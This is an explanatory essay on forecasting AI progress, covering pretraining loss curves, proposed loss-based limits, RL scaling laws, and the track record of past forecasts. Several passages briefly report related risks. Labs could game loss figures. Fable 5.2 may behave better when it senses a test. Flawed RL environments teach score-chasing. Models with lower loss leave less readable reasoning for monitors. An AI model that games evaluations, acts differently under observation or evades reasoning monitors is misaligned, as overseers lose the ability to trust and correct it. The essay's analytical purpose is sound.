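The tokenizer may also distort OpenAI's curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, warns that the figures may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, the curve would hide some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the flat stretch before 2026 look flatter than it was.

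The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly due to how loss was measured. One of his objections is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models were trained more heavily on code. Their loss would then fall faster on code than on other writing, and the bend in 2026 would exaggerate their overall improvement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the shape is a measurement artefact but accepts that it could be, noting that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. All the models were tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift the whole curve more than it would bend it. However, a small sample of one company's code could still favour models with particular programming habits.

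The best available check comes from open models, because anyone can test their base versions. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on ordinary web text, on code and on a mixture of other data, adjusting for their different tokenizers. All the test material was too recent for any of the models to have trained on. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the results. This weakens Ord's objection about code but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more sharply than the open models' developers did.

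Nobody knows the floor (the loss that even a perfect predictor would have) for OpenAI's code either. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the removable loss. If it is 0.4, the same step removes 17%. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his measure.

### What loss is still good for

Pachocki favors loss over benchmarks because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. A lab can also measure loss before starting RL, the stage that could make a model dangerous.

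Loss does track ability over longer periods. In the table, large drops in loss go with large gains in the index. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.14 and the index rose by 27 points. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the measure still correlates well with how good the models seem in real use. He would like to see the same curve plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI did not publish that plot.

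凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that loss now reflects a model's ability far better than compute does, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains; most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train.

Ivanov's data allow a rough estimate of how much loss leaves out. He fitted an equation of this form to the 19 models:

ECI ≈ a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

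Here a and b are constants, and the last term counts the years between releases. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. If two models have base models with the same loss but come out a year apart, the later one should score 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) continued at a fixed loss. Better post-training presumably explains much of this, though the date term also captures everything else that changed over time.

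Loss is therefore most useful to a forecaster when the later training stays the same. A lab can learn a good deal from its next base model's loss if it plans to put that model through an RL programme it already knows well. An outsider who sees two models' losses but knows nothing about their RL could easily misjudge which model is stronger, as GPT-4.5 and o3 show.

### A limit based on loss

Pachocki published the curve partly to support his proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects that as loss falls, current methods of checking alignment will get worse and models will become more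 aware of being tested. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Kaplan agrees that AI systems must not improve themselves without human oversight, and Anthropic had announced four days before his article appeared that it would delay its next pretraining run. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

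A limit on loss misses the gains from RL. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov's estimate suggests that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if open models are representative. It could slow progress less than that, because labs would have a strong incentive to move people and computing power into RL. Pachocki concedes that his measure leaves out advances made after pretraining.

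Kaplan's second objection is that labs could manipulate the loss figure. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or present the test text in an unfamiliar format. Each would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the lab would sacrifice almost nothing. But to look weak on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

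Others have made the same point with a cruder example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating, such as a company training its model to predict several tokens at a time. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company may have hidden. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but that a company could easily sabotage its score on a known dataset.

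The third objection is that a cap might make models more dangerous by pushing labs towards smaller base models with very heavy RL. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), and Kaplan argues that a flaw in even one can teach a model to chase scores in ways its developers never intended. He also reports results from an automated alignment audit of four models that went through post-training at the same time. The scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

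Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak support for his claim. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so some of its good score could reflect better behaviour under observation. More importantly, the comparison varies base model size, not the amount of RL. It gives some reason to think stronger base models are easier to align, but it doesn't show that a small base model with heavy RL would be worse aligned than a large one with less.

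Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan responds that the models used as monitors will improve too, and he still thinks it is riskier to restrict only pretraining and leave RL unrestricted.

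Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, support Pachocki's idea with reservations. They concluded that a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, would help, though less than other ways of slowing down. Their main worry is that if a cap stops large training runs but not research, companies will build up better methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. Suppose OpenAI stopped at 0.73 for six months while its researchers kept up the pace of 2026. The first model after the cap could have a loss of about 0.65, so it would skip the whole window in which Pachocki expects new abilities, and nobody would have been able to study a model inside it. Someone could also steal the unused methods and apply them straight away.

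Larsen and colleagues note that almost any slowdown has this problem in some form. If companies moved computing power away from research, they could later move it back. They still think a delay is usually worth having, and would like the cap much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They also doubt that a cap alone would hold for long, because RL on today's base models may already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something stronger. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, is more hostile to the cap and prefers limits on computing power or a compulsory wait before companies use new models. He doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

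Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after RL: a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the labs, with employee-like access, to test models before release. Both companies have committed to this. Pachocki's proposal leaves open who would judge whether a lab had crossed a limit, and Larsen and colleagues would support it only if a reasonable third party made that judgment.

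## How reinforcement learning results grow with compute

A lab that knows its next base model's loss still has to forecast how much RL will improve the model. Most published scaling laws for RL on language models date from 2025 or later. They differ from pretraining laws in that they predict a pass rate, which can't exceed 100% and may level off well below that, rather than a loss that keeps falling slowly as compute grows. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how fast the pass rate will rise and where it will level off.

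### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed the best-known formula, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute if the model, data and method stayed the same. Cmid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness. At ten times Cmid, a run with B = 1 has made 91% of its gain and one with B = 2 has made 99%. At a tenth of Cmid, they have made 9% and 1%. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

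The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). Most trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model attempt each of them 16 times every 100 steps, with the average pass rate giving one point on the curve. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the pass rate rose sharply in that period before settling into a regular pattern.

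They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extrapolated it to the full 100,000, and the later results followed it closely. They did the same for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolating to 45,000.

These forecasts were easier than they sound because the runs were already leveling off. The fitted values for the largest run were A = 64.5%, Cmid = 10,909 GPU-hours and B = 1.70, so it had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and doubling the compute raised that to 98%. Scout went from 90% to 98%. The results show that a well-designed run stays on its curve as it levels off, which is useful because many RL runs break down instead. They don't show that anyone could have predicted the ceiling while the pass rate was still climbing steeply.

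The choice of formula also affected the estimated ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it implied a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% from both starting points, and the run leveled off at about 65%.

### What moves the ceiling

The fitted values for several runs show that the ceiling depends on more than the amount of compute:

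| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint Cmid (GPU-hours) | Steepness B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |
| Training on mathematics and code: mathematics | 59.5% | 2,896 | 2.05 |
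| Training on mathematics and code: code | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 |

Longer attempts and larger batches raised the performance ceiling but slowed early progress. According to the fitted curves, when the standard run had made half its total gain, the run with longer attempts had made only about 6% of its own. A lab that compared these two methods in a short trial would probably choose the standard one, despite its lower ceiling.

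Some seemingly minor engineering choices also affected the ceiling. RL systems often use one program to generate attempts and another to compute updates, and the two calculate slightly different token probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised it substantially. With one common loss function, the ceiling also depended on the limit on the size of each update.

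Other choices, such as how to average over attempts, how to rescale the rewards, and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed how quickly the run approached its ceiling. But whether a choice affects the ceiling can depend on the rest of the method. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one method, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The ceilings all stayed within about 2 percentage points of one another, which is also the margin of error they estimated from three repeat runs. The arithmetic fix had added 9 points in the original method. In the combined method it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout.

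A run can also stop following its curve. When 10% to 15% of attempts hit the length limit before finishing, training usually became unstable and performance fell. The method closest to DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the stable part of that run would not have predicted the instability, but the rising share of unfinished attempts was a warning sign.

For these reasons, Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) describes the RL laws as most useful for comparing training methods. A lab can run several methods for a while, estimate how well each would eventually perform, and give the full budget to the one with the best estimate. This use is narrower than planning a whole pretraining run from much smaller models.

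### Why early results cannot fix the ceiling

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose two runs both start at a pass rate of 20% with B = 1, and compute is measured in arbitrary units. The low-ceiling run has A = 60% and Cmid = 1, and the high-ceiling run has A = 90% and Cmid = 1.75.

| Compute (illustration) | Low-ceiling run | High-ceiling run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| 0.2 | 26.7% | 27.2% |
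| 1 | 40.0% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 79.6% |

At 0.2 units the runs are half a percentage point apart. Chance alone could move a measured pass rate by that much, even with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each. At 10 units the runs are 23 points apart.

The reason is in the formula. When C is much smaller than Cmid, the gain is approximately

R(C) − R0 ≈ (A − R0) × (C/Cmid)^B

A forecaster can therefore estimate the ratio (A − R0)/Cmid^B from early results, but not A and Cmid separately. In the example, the ratio is 0.4 for both runs (0.4/1 and 0.7/1.75), and any number of other pairs of A and Cmid would give the same value. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate B, so even more curves fit the early data.

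Measuring more often early in the run would help only a little, because the forecaster needs results from where the curve starts to bend, and by then the lab has used a good share of the compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) came to the same conclusion about their own runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Most of those runs stopped well before levelling off, so the team fitted a straight line and didn't try to estimate a ceiling.

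### Straight lines and larger models

The middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. The log-linear law treats it as exactly straight:

R(C) = R0 + b × log(C/Cref)

Here b is the slope and Cref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting pass rate. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Some labs see this pattern in large runs. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the RL system for its model MAI-Thinking-1 as designed for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps.

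A log-linear law must eventually fail, because it would predict a pass rate above 100%. In the example above, the low-ceiling run gains about 16 points as compute increases from 1 to 10 units. The law predicts another 16 points by 100 units, for a pass rate of 73%, but the run would reach only 60%.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

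Both laws fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. After that, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted. Extrapolation to about twice the compute was reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for the average of all five benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning, where scores were noisier.

The fitted ceilings were often unreliable. For the mathematics-only run on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the best fit had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value allowed, and a midpoint above a million GPU-hours. For the mixed run on the same benchmark, the ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

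They also suggest why two different laws can fit equally well. In their model, producing an answer means choosing a strategy and then carrying it out, and RL makes successful strategies more likely. Under simplifying assumptions, both laws closely approximate this process over a limited range. A good fit in that range is therefore weak evidence about which law will hold beyond it.

A lab would also like to predict a large model's RL results from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's pretraining. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They presented the work at ACL, a conference on language technology. They trained 63 models with RL on mathematics problems and measured the failure rate L (one minus the pass rate) on 500 problems kept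 out of training:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the slope, which measures how efficiently a model of that size learns. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would multiply the failure rate by 0.79, for example from 50% to 40%. Larger models had steeper slopes, but the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. As N grows, k approaches a limit, Kmax, and it reaches half that limit when N equals N0.

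The formula, when fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters, correctly predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging, but that model was only a little over twice the size of the next largest. The formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the largest Llama model reached a pass rate of only about 50%, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model, so a forecaster can't tell how good one family will be from how another improves.

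Tan and colleagues assume that the failure rate can keep shrinking towards zero, so their law has a ceiling of 100%. Khatri and colleagues got the same implausible ceiling when they fitted a power law to their largest run. The Qwen2.5 law could therefore be accurate over the range tested but much too optimistic about a longer run.

The base model also affects the slope. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could repeat both stages of training many times. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, showed them examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

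At a given amount of RL compute, pretraining loss predicted the puzzle pass rate well. Models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. As the total budget grew, the best share to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. In mathematics, longer pretraining similarly led to higher scores and faster improvement for a 1-billion-parameter language model. These results support using pretraining loss to forecast performance after RL when the RL method stays the same, though the models were tiny by the labs' standards.

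The choice of score can matter as much here as it does for emergent abilities. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers RL agents that play the game Craftax. Their average reward per game didn't rise smoothly with compute, but their Elo rating, a relative score also used in chess, rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers could extrapolate the rating over as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. This is a much longer extrapolation than in the language-model studies, but it covers only one game and uses a score chosen for its smoothness.

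### Tasks unlike the training tasks

Most of these successful forecasts concern problems very similar to the ones used in training. Khatri and colleagues drew their 1,000 test problems from the same collection as their training problems, and the Qwen2.5 study did the same with its 500. Neither curve is therefore much help in predicting how well a model will do a different task that a customer might want, such as managing a company's accounts.

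Khatri and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024, which they kept out of the training data, rose along with the pass rate on their test problems. With smaller batches, however, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the test problems continued to rise. A lab that tracked only its own test problems would have missed the plateau. Interconnects notes that the study leaves open how the curves change with different training data and how to choose a base model for RL.

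Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved results on other mathematics benchmarks, from school problems to competitions. It made little difference to results on coding and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Cheng and colleagues found stronger effects outside mathematics, but in no consistent direction. After the mathematics-only training, Qwen3-14B rose from 14% to 33% on AIME 2024 and from 29% to 35% on LiveCodeBench. Its scores fell from 66% to 60% for following instructions and from 31% to 23% for using software tools. When they trained Google's Gemma 3 on the same problems, its tool-use score rose from 43% to 53%. Qwen gained 12 points on a planning benchmark, while Gemma lost 4.

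These differences make it hard to forecast a new ability from an RL curve, even a very accurate one. The training data, the base model and the task all affect what carries over. A lab can add training tasks for the abilities it wants, but that changes the data, so the old curve no longer applies.

The measured effect of RL also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On AIME 2024, RL raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But when Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once fell from 90% to 83% after RL, a difference of two problems out of 30 that could be chance. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised that share from 34% to 51%. A model can therefore solve a larger share of problems than the ceiling on its single-attempt pass rate when someone runs many attempts and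 can check the answers.

### Ord's comparison of RL and inference compute

A lab can also get a higher score by using more inference compute on each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used charts published by OpenAI to compare this with using more compute for RL, and concluded that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the RL compute.

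The main evidence is two charts from the launch of o1. In the first, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. In the second, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that slower rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or 4,300 times the RL compute. Ord rounds this to four tenfold increases. A later chart of o1 and o3 shows a similar slope. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

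Ord also compared models by how many tokens they needed. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with roughly a third of the tokens. Since three is about the square root of ten, this agrees with the main estimate. The two base models had almost the same loss on OpenAI's loss curve, so better pretraining can explain little of the saving. GPT-5 also needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks, but Ord had to assume that it received ten times as much RL.

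Ord argues more broadly that RL can't replace growth in pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Ord cites two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, as before, matching one such step would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

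Scaling up RL was still cheap at first because labs had spent so little on it. If RL compute goes from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, the total training cost rises by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In late 2025, Ord thought leading labs were approaching this point, and expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before RL became too expensive to scale up much further. After that, gains from compute would come mainly from longer answers, which cost the lab money every time someone uses the model.

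In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), Ord attributes RL's inefficiency to how little information it gives a model. Late in pretraining, each token of text may provide about 3 bits. An RL attempt graded only as success or failure provides at most 1 bit, and may take 10,000 tokens or more. For tasks that take a million tokens, the model gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, that partial rewards could provide more, and that one bit about success may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web page.

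This argument better explains why RL needs so much compute than why its curve has a shallow slope. If RL were 10,000 times less efficient throughout, its curve would move to the right on a logarithmic axis and keep the same slope. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues, which could happen if attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps.

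### Objections and the evidence from 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference compute is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But it argues that Ord's evidence is thin because the slopes come from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. Ord found a later version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which partly answers this objection. The small number of points remains a problem, as does the reliance on one company's models and mostly one type of mathematics test.

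A more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their method had more than twice the slope of the older method that DeepSeek used. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the ratio may not carry over. But if OpenAI doubled the slope of its own RL curve, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 100 times more RL compute, instead of 10,000 times more. The million-fold estimate is just as sensitive to the slope. If RL needs 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the estimate falls to about 32,000-fold.

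Comparing RL compute with inference compute also makes sense only when both can reach the same score. Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, so the comparison doesn't apply to those tasks. Ord would reply that the new abilities often depend on longer answers, and Epoch AI largely accepts this.

Epoch AI disagrees more strongly about how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, although benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind some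 of that fall.

Progress continued in 2026. On Anthropic's capability index, Claude gained about 22 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, compared with about 16 a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7. OpenAI's pace fell from about 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3 to about 17 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. That slowdown would fit Ord's view that the first gains from RL took unusually little compute, but Anthropic's speedup doesn't.

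Neither trend is a direct test of the exchange rate, because much else changed. Ord assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled, yet OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026. Ord puts the pretraining compute of o3's generation at about 10^25 FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than ten times that in total, so Anthropic can't have obtained its gains by increasing RL compute to thousands of times that amount. Much of the improvement must have come from better methods and base models.

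Ord's estimate is therefore plausible for a fixed method but a poor guide to overall progress. A lab that only enlarged its o1 training run might well have needed 10,000 times the compute, but labs changed their RL methods, tasks and base models at the same time. To measure the exchange rate properly, a lab would have to train one base model with several known amounts of RL and publish its scores at several answer lengths.

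## Why the last run is a weak guide to the next, and how forecasts have fared

No lab has published such an experiment, so forecasters have to rely on released models, each of which differs from the last in several ways at once. They usually fit a trend to the models' scores and extend it, which works as long as whatever raised the scores keeps growing at the same rate. In 2025, one of the main causes of rising scores was growth in RL budgets, which could not continue at that pace for long.

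### RL budgets after o1

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, having trained it with about ten times as much RL compute. Epoch AI asked in 2025 how many more such jumps were possible. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute could therefore keep growing at the faster rate only while it was a small part of a run's total compute.

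How soon RL compute would reach the limit depended on its starting level, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Epoch AI used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in for o1 because the two had similar scores. It estimated that R1's RL training used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for pretraining, and cost about $1 million. That was enough compute to generate roughly 2 trillion tokens of attempts. If o1 used the same amount, o3 used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and two more tenfold increases would take RL past the largest total compute budgets of the time, which were somewhat above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that RL could reach the limit within a year.

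R1's RL compute could be far from o1's. o1 was probably a larger model, which would make its RL take more compute, and nobody outside the two companies knew which of them trained more efficiently. Figures for two other models were of little help. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP of RL, under 1% of the compute used to train its base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP, for 90 steps of 64 problems with eight attempts at each. Both did well on benchmarks, but their developers had first trained them on reasoning written by R1 and o3-mini. Copying a stronger model's reasoning takes little compute, so these figures don't show how much compute it took to develop that reasoning.

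Labs have since disclosed little about their RL budgets, but enough to show that the tenfold jumps could not have continued for long. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP in total and Grok 3 took 3.5 × 10^26. Even if RL accounts for only the difference, it used about 250 times the estimate for R1, and another tenfold jump would have nearly quadrupled the compute for the whole run.

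Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from o3's estimated level in April 2025, it would have reached 6 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2025, more than six times the total training compute of most Claude models released in 2026.

Suppose, hypothetically, that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points to a capability index, and everything else adds 8 points a year. While RL compute grows a thousandfold a year, the index rises by 23 points a year. When that growth slows to fourfold a year, RL's contribution falls from 15 points a year to about 3, and the index rises by about 11. A forecaster who had fitted a line to the earlier data would still predict 23, which is too high even though each tenfold increase in RL compute adds as many points as before.

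### Tasks, methods and AI help with the research

In practice, "everything else" changed too. Epoch AI warned that labs might run short of hard, varied problems with checkable answers, and that the experiments needed to choose tasks and rewards might cost far more than the final run. Anthropic has since built thousands of RL environments. Changing the RL method can raise the highest score a run can reach by several points. OpenAI's base models also began improving several times faster in 2026.

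AI models also do a growing share of the research behind the next model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The people with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured result. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

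METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. Its main public measure was Anthropic's own capability index. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders can check the speed-up against published scores but must take the explanation largely on trust.

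If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows. Progress comes partly from growing training compute, which contributes an amount c each year, and partly from better methods, which contribute a. If total progress doubles and c stays the same, methods must now contribute

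2(c + a) − c = 2a + c

This is 2 + c/a times as much as before, or 2.5 to 3 times if c is between a/2 and a. Finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, calls the labour estimate very uncertain.

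The same index scores allow other explanations. A LessWrong user argues in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that they also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent acceleration to RL, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. A trend line through the scores does not separate these explanations, which imply different forecasts for the next year. A jump from a larger model need not happen again, and the boost from RL may fade as its budget stops growing, but a speed-up from AI research could lead to further speed-ups.

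### The Olympiad, forecast years ahead

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high-school students, with six problems worth a total of 42 points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI had solved five of the problems and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal that year. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

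In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and recorded that Eliezer Yudkowsky had given at least 16%. In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). Its review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), reports that the experts gave a chance of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Their median dates for a gold medal were 2030 and 2035, five and ten years too late.

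A single event can't show that a probability was wrong, but it favours whoever thought it more likely. Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, and seven times the probability that the superforecasters had. The institute had also asked about scores on three benchmarks. Across those and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. All four outcomes depended on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so underestimating them was closer to one mistake than to four.

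Forecasts from an earlier survey proved wrong sooner. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that they expected the best model to score about 13% in June 2022 and 52% in 2025, but the best score in June 2022 was already 50%. Steinhardt's student Alexander Wei thought even these forecasts were too optimistic and predicted 30% for July 2025. By then, Wei was leading the work on OpenAI's Olympiad model.

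Tests of public models would not have corrected these forecasts in time. When the evaluation project MathArena ran the best available models on the 2025 problems, the top scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 13 points, and bronze required 19. OpenAI's result came from an experimental model that the public couldn't use. Anyone forecasting from released models in July 2025 was therefore starting from less than half the score the labs had already reached. The record supports wide ranges for any forecast of a particular achievement several years ahead, but it doesn't show that forecasters always expect too little.

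### METR's time horizons

Shorter-term forecasts have had a better guide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of this kind:

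success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

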